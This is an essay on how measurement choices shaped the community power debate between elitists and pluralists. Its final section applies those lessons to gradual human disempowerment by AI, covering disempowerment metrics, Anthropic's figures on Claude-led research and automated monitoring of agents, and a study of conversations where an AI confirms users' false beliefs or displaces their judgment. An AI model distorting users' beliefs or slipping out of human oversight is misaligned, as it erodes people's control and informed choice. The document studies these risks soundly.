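Two methods can identify the same leaders but disagree about how concentrated power is. Suppose two cities each have 12 reputed leaders, and a researcher checks their influence in three issue areas. In the first city, all 12 are influential in every area. In the second, a different four are influential in each area. A researcher who counts reputed leaders with influence in at least one area will find 12 out of 12 in both cities, even though the leaders in the first look like an elite and those in the second fit Dahl's picture of specialists.

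Conversely, the two methods can produce lists with no names in common, yet both suggest that a handful of people dominate. For example, judges might name six businessmen while the record of decisions points to six officials who prevail on everything.

The studies therefore have to be read separately on each question. A dash means that the accounts cited above don't settle the matter.

| Place | Do the methods or studies name the same people? | Do they agree on how concentrated power is? |
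|---|---|---|
| Two New York communities (Blankenship) | Considerable overlap | – |
| Lansing (Clelland) | Few influential people were missing from the judges' list | – |
| Dallas (Thometz) | – | Yes, according to Domhoff |
| Atlanta (Hunter, Jennings) | 23 of Hunter's top 27 | No, according to Rice; yes, according to Domhoff |
| New Haven (Dahl, Domhoff) | – | No |

Researchers who agree on the people involved and largely on what they did may still classify the result differently. In Atlanta, black voters had become more than a quarter of the electorate after the end of the white primary, which had kept them out of the Democratic Party's nominating elections. The mayors of the 1950s and 1960s won with a coalition of white business interests and black voters, in which the black community was the junior partner. A researcher could describe this as an elite with useful allies or as a coalition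 with unequal members. Domhoff counts Stone's work on Atlanta as support for Hunter, while Schumaker places Stone's 1989 book in a revised pluralist tradition because the officials in it have their own aims and recruit private partners to get things done.

In his own study of Lawrence, Kansas, Schumaker ranked local notables by reputation, but he also compared the outcomes of issues with what different kinds of people had wanted. He estimated that economic elites had less power than elected representatives and citizens. This comparison can credit a group with an outcome that it wanted but did not bring about, a problem Schumaker tried to reduce by separating direct from indirect influence. Unlike a list of names, though, it can be used to estimate how much influence a group had.

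### When do the methods agree?

Researchers who used more than one method on the same city usually seem to have found many of the same prominent people with each, but rarely all of them. The lists probably agreed most at the top. Complete agreement would be suspicious if the methods relied on the same informants. Only a few places have been studied this way, and the overlap figures rarely use the same denominator, so it isn't possible to give a typical percentage.

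The methods should agree more in small communities, where the same few people are active in everything, and in places where prominent businessmen take a direct part in local projects. Clelland thought business leaders were relatively powerful in Lansing partly because government played a secondary role there and few issues were controversial. In such a city, the people with general reputations as leaders are likely to be the ones who organize a hospital drive. Where elected officials run large programs, or issues bring in new groups, a list of participants will include many people whom judges don't think of as the city's leaders. The pluralists may therefore have been right to call Atlanta and Dallas unusual, though Lansing and Blankenship's communities show that the overlap also occurred outside the South.

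There is much less agreement about how concentrated power is. This suggests that the method effect remaining after allowing for differences between cities more likely enters when researchers go from a list of people to a statement about the whole city than when they draw up the list. If the reputational method had picked the wrong people, Jennings and Clelland should have found that many important decision-makers were missing or that the reputed leaders had little influence, and they found neither. A reputational researcher can easily treat a set of prominent people as a group that rules together, while a decisional researcher can treat the same people as specialists because each appears in the file on a different decision.

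## Do the methods measure the same thing?

Some researchers agreed about who Atlanta's leaders were but disagreed about how concentrated power was. They may have been answering different questions, in which case their measurements could differ and both be sound, just as a town's average income can rise while its average wealth falls. Or they may have found much the same thing and described it in different words. Either possibility would change what it means to call the community power findings artifacts of the method.

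### Roles, reputations and wins

Anton thought that reputational researchers studied a city's system of roles while pluralists studied the power of individuals, and that each camp therefore chose techniques that suited its purpose. But he questioned whether the pluralist method, then the more popular one, was adequate.

The difference between counting individuals and counting roles matters whenever people change jobs. Suppose the president of a city's largest bank is decisive on four issues over ten years, but three people hold the post in that time. One is president for two of the issues and the others for one each. A researcher could correctly report either three influential individuals, only one of whom prevailed more than once, or a single post that was decisive on all four issues.

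The same distinction affects how we judge the reliability of a reputational list. Olmsted's panels of leading citizens changed substantially between 1943 and 1949, which looks like instability if the aim is to measure individuals. If the aim is to map roles, the new names may belong to people who took over the same posts. But Anton's division doesn't fit the famous studies perfectly. Hunter's judges picked people rather than posts, and Dahl's account of New Haven under Mayor Lee depended heavily on what Lee could do because he was mayor.

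Gamson defends the reputational method by arguing that reputation is a resource worth measuring for its own sake. His defense rests on a different distinction, between having a resource and using it. A survey of bank balances can be accurate even if some rich people spend very little. Likewise, a study can measure reputation accurately even if some people with great reputations never use them, or use them and lose.

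In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) argued that power differs from a resource because it is a relationship, which nobody can possess alone. A threat works only if the other person fears the penalty more than he dislikes giving in. Even a perfect measure of someone's reputation for power would therefore leave out the other person's preferences, which also affect the result.

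People with a reputation for power can still lose on a major issue, as happened in Seattle. *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (Wolfinger 1971) cites research there by Delbert Miller, who used the reputational method and identified a power structure of big businessmen. Miller reported that the most important issue during his research was a proposed right-to-work law, which would have banned contracts that require workers to join or pay a union. Most of his top leaders favored the law but were afraid to support it publicly, and it failed. By Gamson's standard, Miller's list could still be accurate, because it recorded a resource that the businessmen didn't dare to use, but it would be a poor guide to who won. Right-to-work laws are usually state laws, though, so the same men might have lost on this issue and still dominated the city's own affairs.

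A record of who prevailed can also combine several different things. Bachrach and Baratz complained that nearly all the published studies used "power" and "influence" interchangeably. They proposed four terms:

- Power, when people comply because they fear a penalty.
- Influence, when one person changes another's course of action without a threat.
- Authority, when people comply because the demand seems reasonable by their own values.
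- Force, when someone gets his way without the other's compliance.

Bachrach and Baratz imagined a Southern town where most white citizens obey a federal court's desegregation order. Local officials fear a contempt charge, and businessmen fear a boycott. Some moderates accept the court's reasoning, and others accept only its right to rule. Another group thinks the order is wrong but follows people it respects. A researcher who recorded only the outcome would count one win for the court, although only the officials and businessmen had yielded to power as Bachrach and Baratz defined it. Dahl's account of urban renewal is ambiguous in the same way, since the Chamber of Commerce may have supported Mayor Lee because it agreed with him, not because he had power over it.

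The camps also focused on different people. *Community Power Studies* explains that pluralists could show that no small elite controlled a city like New Haven, while their critics could show that its less privileged residents had little say. Both findings can be true at once. The entry also distinguishes "power over" others from "power to" do something jointly that nobody could do alone. A mayor and a group of bankers who rebuild a downtown together have "power to," but residents who had no part in the plan may experience it as "power over."

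### Monopoly, oligopoly and a test for wording

Presthus remarked that one camp used the word "elitism" for monopoly and the other used "pluralism" for oligopoly. This suggests a simpler explanation, that both camps found power held by a few but described it differently. Kenneth Prewitt and Alan Stone, whom Rice cites, likewise concluded that the evidence from either camp shows a small group governing American cities. Rice thinks the long debate was about "what appears to be an insignificant concern."

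However, a monopoly differs from an oligopoly. Shoppers have few choices whether a town has one grocery store or four, but with four they can leave a store that overcharges them. That difference largely disappears if the four owners fix prices together. Presthus's comparison therefore suggests that the labels exaggerated the disagreement, but it doesn't show that the disagreement was only about labels, because we would still need to know whether a city's few leaders compete.

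One way to find out is to drop both labels and ask each camp the same concrete questions about the same city, such as who gets their way when the mayor and the bankers want different things, and how many of the people who decided one issue had also decided the previous one. If the answers match, the camps differ only in wording. If they don't, at least one camp is wrong about a fact.

A numerical measure can help with part of this. Economists often measure market concentration by squaring each firm's share and adding the results, and we can do the same for the decisive places in the invented city. With the original four issues, two people held two of the 20 places each and 16 people held one each. The sum is .06, the same as if about 17 people were equally decisive. With redevelopment, the highway, the garage and the hospital, the sum is .125, the same as if eight people were equally decisive.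 Two researchers who accept the same record must get the same figure, so if one calls eight people an elite and the other calls that pluralism, they disagree only about which word to use.

The figure can't show whether the eight people work together or against one another, so a researcher also needs cases in which they wanted different things.

By this test, some of the disputes were largely about wording. Writers could agree on every election and contract in Atlanta and still differ over whether to call the mayors' coalition an elite with useful allies or a coalition with unequal members. The dispute between Dahl and Domhoff over who started urban renewal in New Haven is about facts, and letters or minutes could settle it. Hunter and Dahl also disagreed about a fact, whether the same people prevail from one issue to the next, but both could have been right because they studied different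 cities. Presthus's remark applies much better to their rough agreement on how few people had direct influence than to the rest of the controversy.

### Issues that never reach a decision

It is also possible that neither camp measured an important form of power. According to Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Bachrach and Baratz criticized *Who Governs?* in 1962, a year after it appeared, because Dahl had counted the people who initiated or vetoed proposals but had ignored the ability to stop a proposal from being considered at all. By one count, their article was the most cited that the *American Political Science Review* published between 1945 and 2005. In a commentary on the article, Stone (2006) calls it a third way that was neither elitist nor pluralist, and notes that it did not defend Hunter's method.

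In a nondecision, an issue is kept off the agenda, so no decision on it is ever recorded. A council's vote to do nothing is not a nondecision, because someone has raised the issue with the council and the vote appears in the minutes. Bachrach and Baratz wrote in 1963 that a community's values, its accepted rules, existing power relations and the instruments of force can all stop a grievance from becoming an issue. They called the standing advantage that such arrangements give some people the "mobilization of bias," a phrase they borrowed from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider.

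Bachrach and Baratz used the example of a small town that Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman had described in *Small Town in Mass Society* (1958) under the name Springdale. The school administrators there had serious grievances but kept quiet because they knew that rural values prevailed, that few of the town's leaders were professionals, and that the town settled everything by unanimous vote. Bachrach and Baratz admitted that the administrators had decided to keep quiet, but no one else had decided anything about their complaints.

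An invented case shows how much the decisional method could miss. Suppose the residents of a city have ten serious grievances. Four become public issues, and different people win each one. The same three businessmen stop the other six in private conversations before anyone makes a proposal. A researcher who reconstructs the four decisions will report a pluralist finding, although the three businessmen prevailed on six grievances. More interviews about the four decisions may not help, because the six blocked grievances aren't among them.

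People can also limit a proposal before it is made. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the "rule of anticipated reactions." Bachrach and Baratz gave the example of a president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass. His perfect record doesn't show that he has power over Congress. They suspected something similar in New Haven. Mayor Lee had set up a commission of prominent citizens to support urban renewal, and it never objected to his plans. Dahl saw this as a sign that business did not dominate the program. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the commission, or the interests behind it, might have been so powerful that Lee proposed nothing it would oppose.

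Wolfinger answered that the commission's silence was only one piece of Dahl's evidence. He also cited the size of the program. By 1966 New Haven's renewal money came to $790 per resident by one measure, compared with an average of about $54 for all cities. Lee was evidently not timid, but the figures don't show whose plans he was carrying out, because business leaders who wanted renewal had no reason to restrain him.

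### Could evidence ever count against a nondecision?

The most serious objection was that researchers who look for nondecisions can find an elite anywhere. They can conclude that businessmen rule openly if they win, that the issue mattered little to them if they lose, and that they must have kept the matter quiet if nothing happens. In *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power* (1968), Merelman called Bachrach, Baratz and their allies "neo-elitists" and invoked the philosopher Karl Popper's rule that it must be possible for evidence to prove a scientific theory false.

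Merelman also doubted that an elite could suppress issues indefinitely. Leaders in different positions come into conflict with one another, and even Springdale's small, homogeneous elite couldn't always maintain a consensus. Political activists tend to have strong beliefs and want to act on them. This is a good argument against the existence of an elite that never has to fight in public, but an elite that suppresses only a few important issues could still exist.

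In 1971 Wolfinger objected that the idea of nondecisions rested on unrealistic assumptions about politics, that it required data that were difficult or impossible to collect, and that even the available data wouldn't support sensible conclusions about who had power. His best evidence came from Bachrach and Baratz's 1970 book on Baltimore, which defined a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Wolfinger pointed out that this seems to include every case in which the decision-maker wins.

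Their examples had the same problem, because it seems they could have counted almost any appointment or policy as a nondecision. They counted conservative appointments to Baltimore's boards, but also liberal majorities on its task forces. They even counted the main business association's support for racial integration, because they thought it widened the gap between middle-class and militant black residents.

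Wolfinger also read Springdale differently. When a Community Club there built up enough support for a proposal, the village board would adopt it for fear that the club's supporters would run candidates against board members. In this case, anticipated reactions gave ordinary residents influence over officials. A researcher who assumes that silence always benefits an elite would miss this influence.

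These arguments are stronger against the broad 1970 definition than against the one from 1963. The 1963 paper conceded that nobody can observe a nondecision directly, but held that researchers can observe the grievance and the rules or customs that stand in its way. Researchers can therefore check whether most residents have the grievance, and if they don't, there was nothing to suppress. Wolfinger wrote that Bachrach and Baratz surveyed Baltimore's residents but hardly used the results. They also never described who received the city's benefits and who bore its burdens. Their failure to carry out the method doesn't show that it couldn't work.

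The political scientist Frederick Frey tried to separate the idea of nonissues from the dispute between elitists and pluralists. In *Comment*, published with Wolfinger's article, he said he didn't intend his essay as another attack in that dispute. In a passage Baldwin quotes, he noted that *Who Governs?* itself says much about nonissues, political myths and rules that favor some people over others. Dahl had evidently not overlooked this side of politics, even though his count of successful proposals left it out.

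Wolfinger's *Rejoinder to Frey's "Comment"* listed the points on which he and Frey agreed. Both found Bachrach and Baratz's research procedures unsatisfactory. They also thought that researchers could usefully study policy issue by issue, and that nondecisions were no reason to attack Dahl's book in particular. Frey therefore conceded much of the criticism of the research but kept the question that the research was meant to answer.

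Comparing cities could make that question testable. Suppose 12 mill towns have equally dirty air, and pollution becomes a public issue in nine of them. Someone might explain the silence in the other three by claiming that a dominant employer kept the issue quiet, but that claim fails if none of the three has such an employer. Baldwin raises a difficulty that remains even with a good comparison, using the case of Gary, Indiana, the subject of Matthew Crenson's 1971 book on air pollution. The sociologist Steven Lukes later discussed why Gary's steelworkers put up with bad air, and repeatedly assumed that cleaning it would not eliminate jobs. If it would have, the workers may have been choosing between clean air and jobs, both of which they wanted.

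Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the concept of nondecisions combined covert control, in which somebody acts to keep an issue quiet, with a general mobilization of bias, in which rules or customs keep it quiet without anyone acting. This distinction matters in the invented city with ten grievances. The businessmen's private conversations were events, and a researcher who began with the grievances might discover those conversations by asking what had happened to each grievance. Debnam thought that decision-making analysis could meet any requirement of the concept.

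Now suppose that custom stopped the six grievances and the three businessmen did nothing. A researcher could no longer credit the businessmen with six victories, and might reasonably deny that anyone had exercised power. The residents would still have had no influence over six of the ten things they cared about, but a count of winners would miss this because nobody won on those six.

### A biased measure or a measure of something else?

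A bathroom scale that always reads three pounds too high is a biased measure of weight, but its owner can correct it by subtracting three pounds. No such correction can turn a tape measure's accurate reading of height into a weight. Because tall people tend to be heavy, the scale and the tape will often rank people in a similar order, but both rankings can be correct even where they differ.

Baldwin's account of the community power debate supports the first comparison. He argues that the dispute was about methods and operational definitions, the rules researchers use to turn a concept into something they can observe, and had little to do with Dahl's concept of power. Dahl held that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. *Who Governs?* used six operational measures of influence, and Bachrach and Baratz attacked only one of them. If Dahl's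 concept covers control of the agenda, as Baldwin believes, then a count of successful proposals is an incomplete measure of power, and it will be biased wherever the same few people control what gets proposed. On Anton's account, by contrast, the camps were measuring two different things from the start.

Which description fits depends on what the researcher claims. Hunter's list could be a sound measure of reputation, but he also concluded that the top group set Atlanta's policy. Evidence about decisions can count against that conclusion because it is about who gets others to do things. Dahl's counts could be a sound measure of who prevailed in three issue-areas, but a claim about who governs New Haven based on them can be challenged in the same way. The argument that the two camps asked different questions is therefore a better defense of their data than of their conclusions.

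The two possibilities also have different consequences for the comparative reviews. If both methods measure the same quantity, a finding is an artifact to the extent that it would disappear with a better measure in the same city. Combining the methods could then help, especially if they are biased in opposite directions.

If the two methods measure different quantities, the association in the reviews could exist even if every study measured its quantity perfectly. Suppose a small group has most of the reputation in 60 percent of cities, and a small group wins most of the decisions in 40 percent. Researchers who measured each of these without error, in similar cities, would report pyramids in 60 percent of reputational studies and 40 percent of decisional ones. That is a correlation of .2, about the size of the method effect that seemed likely after allowing for other explanations. No single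 finding would be an artifact, but reviewers would be wrong to classify both concentrated reputation and concentrated success as "pyramidal", or to average the two, because they are different quantities.

We can't tell from the reviews' correlations which of these is true, but we can from some of the procedural faults. Moving the cut-off on a list of leaders can make a close-knit group look loose, although nobody's reputation has changed. Merging several issues into one can reduce the overlap between decisions without anyone losing influence. These choices can distort findings even about what the method is supposed to measure, so different questions can't account for all of the method effect.

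The word "artifact" therefore fits some of the conclusions about whole cities better than it fits the lists they were based on. Miller's Seattle businessmen may really have had the reputation that his informants gave them. Whether they also formed a power structure depends on how often they lost fights like the one over the right-to-work law.

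## Could the choice of indicator decide whether a loss of human influence to AI is detected?

Hunter and Dahl studied which people in a city had power. Some researchers now ask whether people in general could lose power to artificial intelligence, and they also need an indicator of power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that such a loss could happen slowly, without any AI system seizing control.

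Their argument starts from why governments, markets and cultures serve people at all. People can steer these institutions deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter even more that the institutions need people's work. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it can't treat them too badly, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI systems can do the work better or more cheaply, each company and government has a reason to switch, and those that hold back fall behind. The institutions then depend less on people and have less reason to serve them. The closest existing parallel is rentier states, which live on oil revenue and can neglect their taxpayers.

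Disempowerment here means a loss of people's effective influence over the institutions and outcomes that affect them. If it were absolute, people would struggle to meet even basic needs. Relative disempowerment would be harder to notice, because people might live well while their influence shrank. The economy could grow, crime could fall, and elections could continue. Politicians would still formally make decisions, but they might increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them.

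### What the proposed metrics would record

Kulveit and colleagues suggest metrics for three areas:

- Economic metrics include labor's share of GDP, AI's share as a separate category, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision.
- Cultural metrics include the share of widely consumed content that people create, how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems are, and how well AI systems can persuade people or affect their emotions.
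- Political metrics include the complexity of legislation, the role of AI systems in law, policy and security, and how well democratic procedures still influence outcomes.

These metrics don't correspond neatly to the three methods of the community power studies. The fraction of corporate decisions is a decisional measure. The role of AI in the courts could be positional or decisional, depending on whether a researcher counts judges or rulings. None of the metrics is based on asking people who they think is in charge, so none is reputational. Several instead measure who does the work, which lesser officials did in Hunter's Atlanta.

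Each kind of indicator would miss some losses of influence:

| What the indicator records | Example | A loss it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the post | Share of judges, ministers and directors who are human | Officials keep their posts but sign whatever a system recommends |
| Who makes the decision | Fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make | Managers choose freely, but only among three options that a system has shortlisted |
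| Whom people regard as being in charge | Survey of employees or voters | People credit the official whose name is on the letter |
| Who does the work | Labor's share of GDP | People keep their jobs, but AI systems decide what they work on |

Suppose ten officials at a permit office decide 1,000 applications a year. The office then buys a system that recommends a decision on each one, and a few years later the officials reject its recommendation only ten times a year.

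| Indicator | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts held by people | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Decisions signed by a person | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants who say the officials are in charge | 90% | 88% |
| Decisions that depart from a recommendation | – | 10 |

Only the last row suggests that anything important has changed, and even that row is ambiguous. The officials may be signing without reading, or they may agree with the system because its developers built it to apply the officials' own standards. Dahl faced the same difficulty with the commission of prominent citizens that never objected to Mayor Lee's plans for New Haven.

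### AI research at an AI company

Anthropic uses its AI model Claude to help build its next models and has published several measures of Claude's contribution. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, built from Slack messages and other internal records of work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains its scale, which comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. At level 0 no AI is involved. At level 3 an AI system can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5 it would find a problem, decide how to solve it, and develop, test and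 deploy the solution with no human involvement.

| Indicator | Latest value | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | More than 80% | May 2026 |
| Research and development in which Claude collaborates or leads | More than 90% | August 2026 |
| Research and development that Claude leads | 26% | August 2026 |
| Research and development that Claude does fully autonomously | None of the work measured | August 2026 |

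The share of work led by Claude rose steeply, whether measured from the less than 1 percent that Mint reports for February or the 1 percent that Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports for March.

The last three rows use the same scale and differ only in the cut-off. A reader who wants to know whether people still control AI research at Anthropic could therefore choose zero, 26 percent or a figure above 90 percent. The cut-off on Hunter's list of leaders raised the same problem.

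Full autonomy is a particularly insensitive cut-off. The share of work that Claude leads could rise from 26 to 95 percent while the share at level 5 stayed at zero, if a person still supervised everything. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, made a related criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR wrote that the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

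Asking whether people still set a company's research priorities would be just as insensitive a measure. In a study that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents, copies of the model that work on their own, investigated whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. Claude therefore appears to have made all the decisions if one counts experiments, but none if one counts research problems. Dahl's choice between counting issue-areas and counting decisions mattered in the same way.

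Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor, also published an update on automating research in early September. Comparing the two companies would mean little unless both divided up the work in the same way.

### Does a larger share for AI mean less influence for people?

The share of code that Claude writes is also a weak guide to how much code people write. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and personally wrote 97 of them. At the new rate, that engineer would merge 800 lines a day. If Claude wrote 80 percent of them, the engineer would write 160, more than in 2024. If Claude wrote 90 percent, the engineer would write 80, fewer than in 2024. The engineer's share would fall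 sharply in both cases.

Even an engineer who writes no code may have more influence than before. In a separate study of its programming tool Claude Code, Anthropic found that in a typical session people make most decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. If experts delegate more because they can give better instructions, people may have more control when Claude does a large share of the work. Claude might do a smaller share for a novice who accepts every suggestion, even though the novice has less control.

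Anthropic's figures on how much AI speeds up its work vary about as much as its figures on who does the work. Engineers merged eight times as much code, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast.

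These figures need not conflict, because lines of code, personal output and the pace of research are different quantities. The poll is closest to the reputational method, since it relies on impressions. METR cites its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to similar surveys.

The published figures also don't show how closely people supervise the work that Claude leads. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automated monitor screened every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. According to Mint, another automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people. These are security checks, and researchers presumably also look at the results of their own projects. But "a human supervises" could describe a researcher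 who reads every line or one who glances at a summary, and both would count as level 4.

Anthropic made all of these measurements itself. It has a commercial reason to show that Claude does a great deal and a political reason to show that people remain in control, so its interests don't all favor the same answer. Still, outsiders can't check how tasks were classified without the internal records. Claude also judged the results of some of the company's other tests. In one, a Claude model proposed a next step at each of 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, decided whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. The model's step won 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. The company had picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement, so the result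 doesn't show that Claude has better judgment in general. The test also measures how well Claude chooses, not whether anyone follows its advice.

### What transcripts show and how users rated them

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines how people use Claude in everyday life. It compares two indicators on the same conversations, much as some community researchers used two methods in the same city. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two are at Anthropic.

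They define a narrower kind of disempowerment, which concerns one person in one situation. People are "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for such harm:

- Reality distortion potential, as when Claude confirms a user's belief in a plot against him.
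- Value judgment distortion potential, as when a user relies on Claude to say who is right and who is wrong.
- Action distortion potential, as when a user asks for the exact wording of romantic messages and appears to send them unchanged.

The main sample was 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One version of Claude screened out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable version rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The most common severe rating was for reality distortion potential, at 0.076 percent, or about one conversation in 1,300. The raters found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs of a distorted action in 0.018 percent. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1 percent of those about software.

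Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. But the share was well below average where there were signs that users had actually acted against their own values or adopted judgments that weren't their own.

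Someone who relied on user ratings would therefore miss many of the conversations that worried the raters. The low ratings also don't show that users can detect the other harms. The raters often identified distorted actions and judgments by the user's own expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me", and a user who has just expressed regret is unlikely to click thumbs up. User ratings may reveal a loss only after the user has noticed it.

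The ratings and the transcripts may measure different things. Nobody asked users who was in charge, and they may have clicked thumbs up because the advice was good. Potential for disempowerment isn't the same as harm, as Sharma and colleagues illustrate with the example of a doctor. The doctor controls a patient's access to medicine and much of what the patient knows about his illness, which creates that potential, but the patient may be well served and right to be satisfied. Users also chose whether to rate conversations, and each rating covered a whole conversation rather than one answer.

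The transcript ratings have weaknesses too. Over 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A rater who called everything "mild" would be within one level of every answer except "severe." The raters also looked for "authority projection", in which a user treats Claude as a superior. This resembles a measure of reputation, and among conversations with at least moderate potential, those with more authority projection had more signs of actual harm. However, the raters also flagged conversations in which users made Claude call *them* "Master", and this reversed relationship was the second most common kind among the 539 conversations that the researchers analyzed for authority projection.

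User approval also matters because companies use human feedback to train their models. If people reward answers that weaken their own judgment, training could produce more of them. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and picked the answers that the program scored highest. This neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering answers much.

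### A wrong level can still show the right change

Most community power studies described a city at a single point in time, but disempowerment is a change over time. An indicator can measure that change correctly even if it mismeasures the level of influence.

Suppose people's influence, H, can range from 0 to 100, and an indicator M depends on it in a straight line:

M = a + bH

Here a is a constant bias, and b is how far the indicator moves when influence changes by one point. If a and b stay the same, the indicator changes by b times the change in influence, and the bias cancels out. The table shows how five indicators change when influence falls from 80 to 60.

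| Indicator | a | b | M before | M after | Change in M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads too high | 15 | 1 | 95 | 75 | –20 |
| Reads too low | –15 | 1 | 65 | 45 | –20 |
| Barely responds | 90 | 0.05 | 94 | 93 | –1 |
| Bias drifts upward | 0, then 20 | 1 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Becomes more sensitive | 0 | 1, then 1.3 | 80 | 78 | –2 |

The top two indicators put people's influence at levels 30 points apart, but both show the whole decline. If b were fixed and there were no other source of error, a decline could stay hidden only if b were close to zero or a had drifted. The last row shows that a change in b can also hide a decline. Real indicators also fluctuate by chance, so if M usually moves by three points from year to year, nobody will notice a one-point fall.

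Walton and other reviewers found that community power studies using different methods reached different results. If that difference was a constant bias, researchers could have removed it by using the same method in the same city every few years and looking only at changes. The best-documented lesson of the community power debate, that two methods give different levels, is therefore less relevant to a decline in human influence than it first appears.

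The analogy is stronger for methods that could produce only one answer, such as a single ranking by general influence. Likewise, a count of human signatures can't fall while the law requires one, so its b is zero. The shares of ministers and judges who are human have the same weakness. The permit office would have reported perfect human control every year, so tracking the figure for longer would not have helped.

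A more practical problem is that the sample can change over time. In the user-rated conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The kinds of people who give feedback may have changed, or users may have become more comfortable talking about personal problems. Better models may also have left users with fewer simple failures to complain about. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rated conversations, or 2 percent, show this potential. If 300 complaints about simple failures disappear, the same 20 conversations make up 2.9 percent of the remaining 700, so the rate rises by nearly half without any change in human influence.

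Conversations about high-risk subjects had become more common, but the researchers found that the rates also rose within those subjects, so the change in subject matter can't explain the whole increase. They could not determine whether the other possible explanations were correct.

Some of the metrics that Kulveit and colleagues propose could mislead in similar ways. One is the complexity of legislation. Laws may become more complex because legislators add exceptions, with no AI involved. They could also become shorter and clearer because an AI system drafts them well, even if legislators no longer write or amend them. Someone relying on this metric would then see signs that people had gained influence when they had lost some.

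The relationship between an indicator and human influence may also not be linear. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified economic model in which AI gradually takes over every task. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. If human influence falls steadily throughout, b for wages is negative in the early period and positive later. An economist tracking wages would see them rise for years and start to fall only after much of the influence had already been lost.

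A constant bias also does not cancel out when the question is about a threshold. Kulveit and colleagues ask at what point human influence becomes critically compromised. Suppose that point is an influence of 50, and a government plans to act when its indicator reaches 50. If the indicator reads 15 points too high, the government will act only when influence has fallen to 35. The old argument about levels therefore still matters for this kind of warning.

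### Is there a loss to detect?

An indicator that shows no decline may be right. Kulveit and colleagues have not measured a general decline in human influence. They argue that one could happen, support the argument with historical parallels, and acknowledge that we often have no external reference point for measuring how far institutions serve people.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such gradual scenarios include too little about how societies work. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that reinforces the loss of human influence, as when AI companies use their wealth to lobby for weaker rules and become richer still. Jedlička says they leave out opposing feedback, such as political movements, organized resistance and people's tendency to push back when they feel their freedom is threatened. In his view, they therefore depict a society that slides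 toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

This objection holds even though Kulveit and colleagues describe several mechanisms for the hypothesis, including competition between companies and the state's declining need for taxpayers. They also discuss regulation, taxes on AI revenue and cultural norms against excessive delegation, but expect competition to weaken such measures. Nobody has yet demonstrated that competition would be strong enough to do so across a whole society. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for regulation and a slower pace of development, as Ghaffary reports, and President Trump rejected new rules and called the fears about AI "a hoax". The opposition that Jedlička expects clearly exists, but so does resistance to it, and a few days of public argument can't show which will prevail.

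Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone doesn't establish disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace a system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Two companies might each let AI lead 26 percent of their research, but one still has staff who could take the work back and the other has let them go. The indicator is the same for both, though their positions are very different. Kulveit and colleagues worry about the second case, since they expect companies and individuals to stop investing in skills that AI will soon replace. A measure of current decisions would not show the loss of those skills until someone tried to reverse the delegation.

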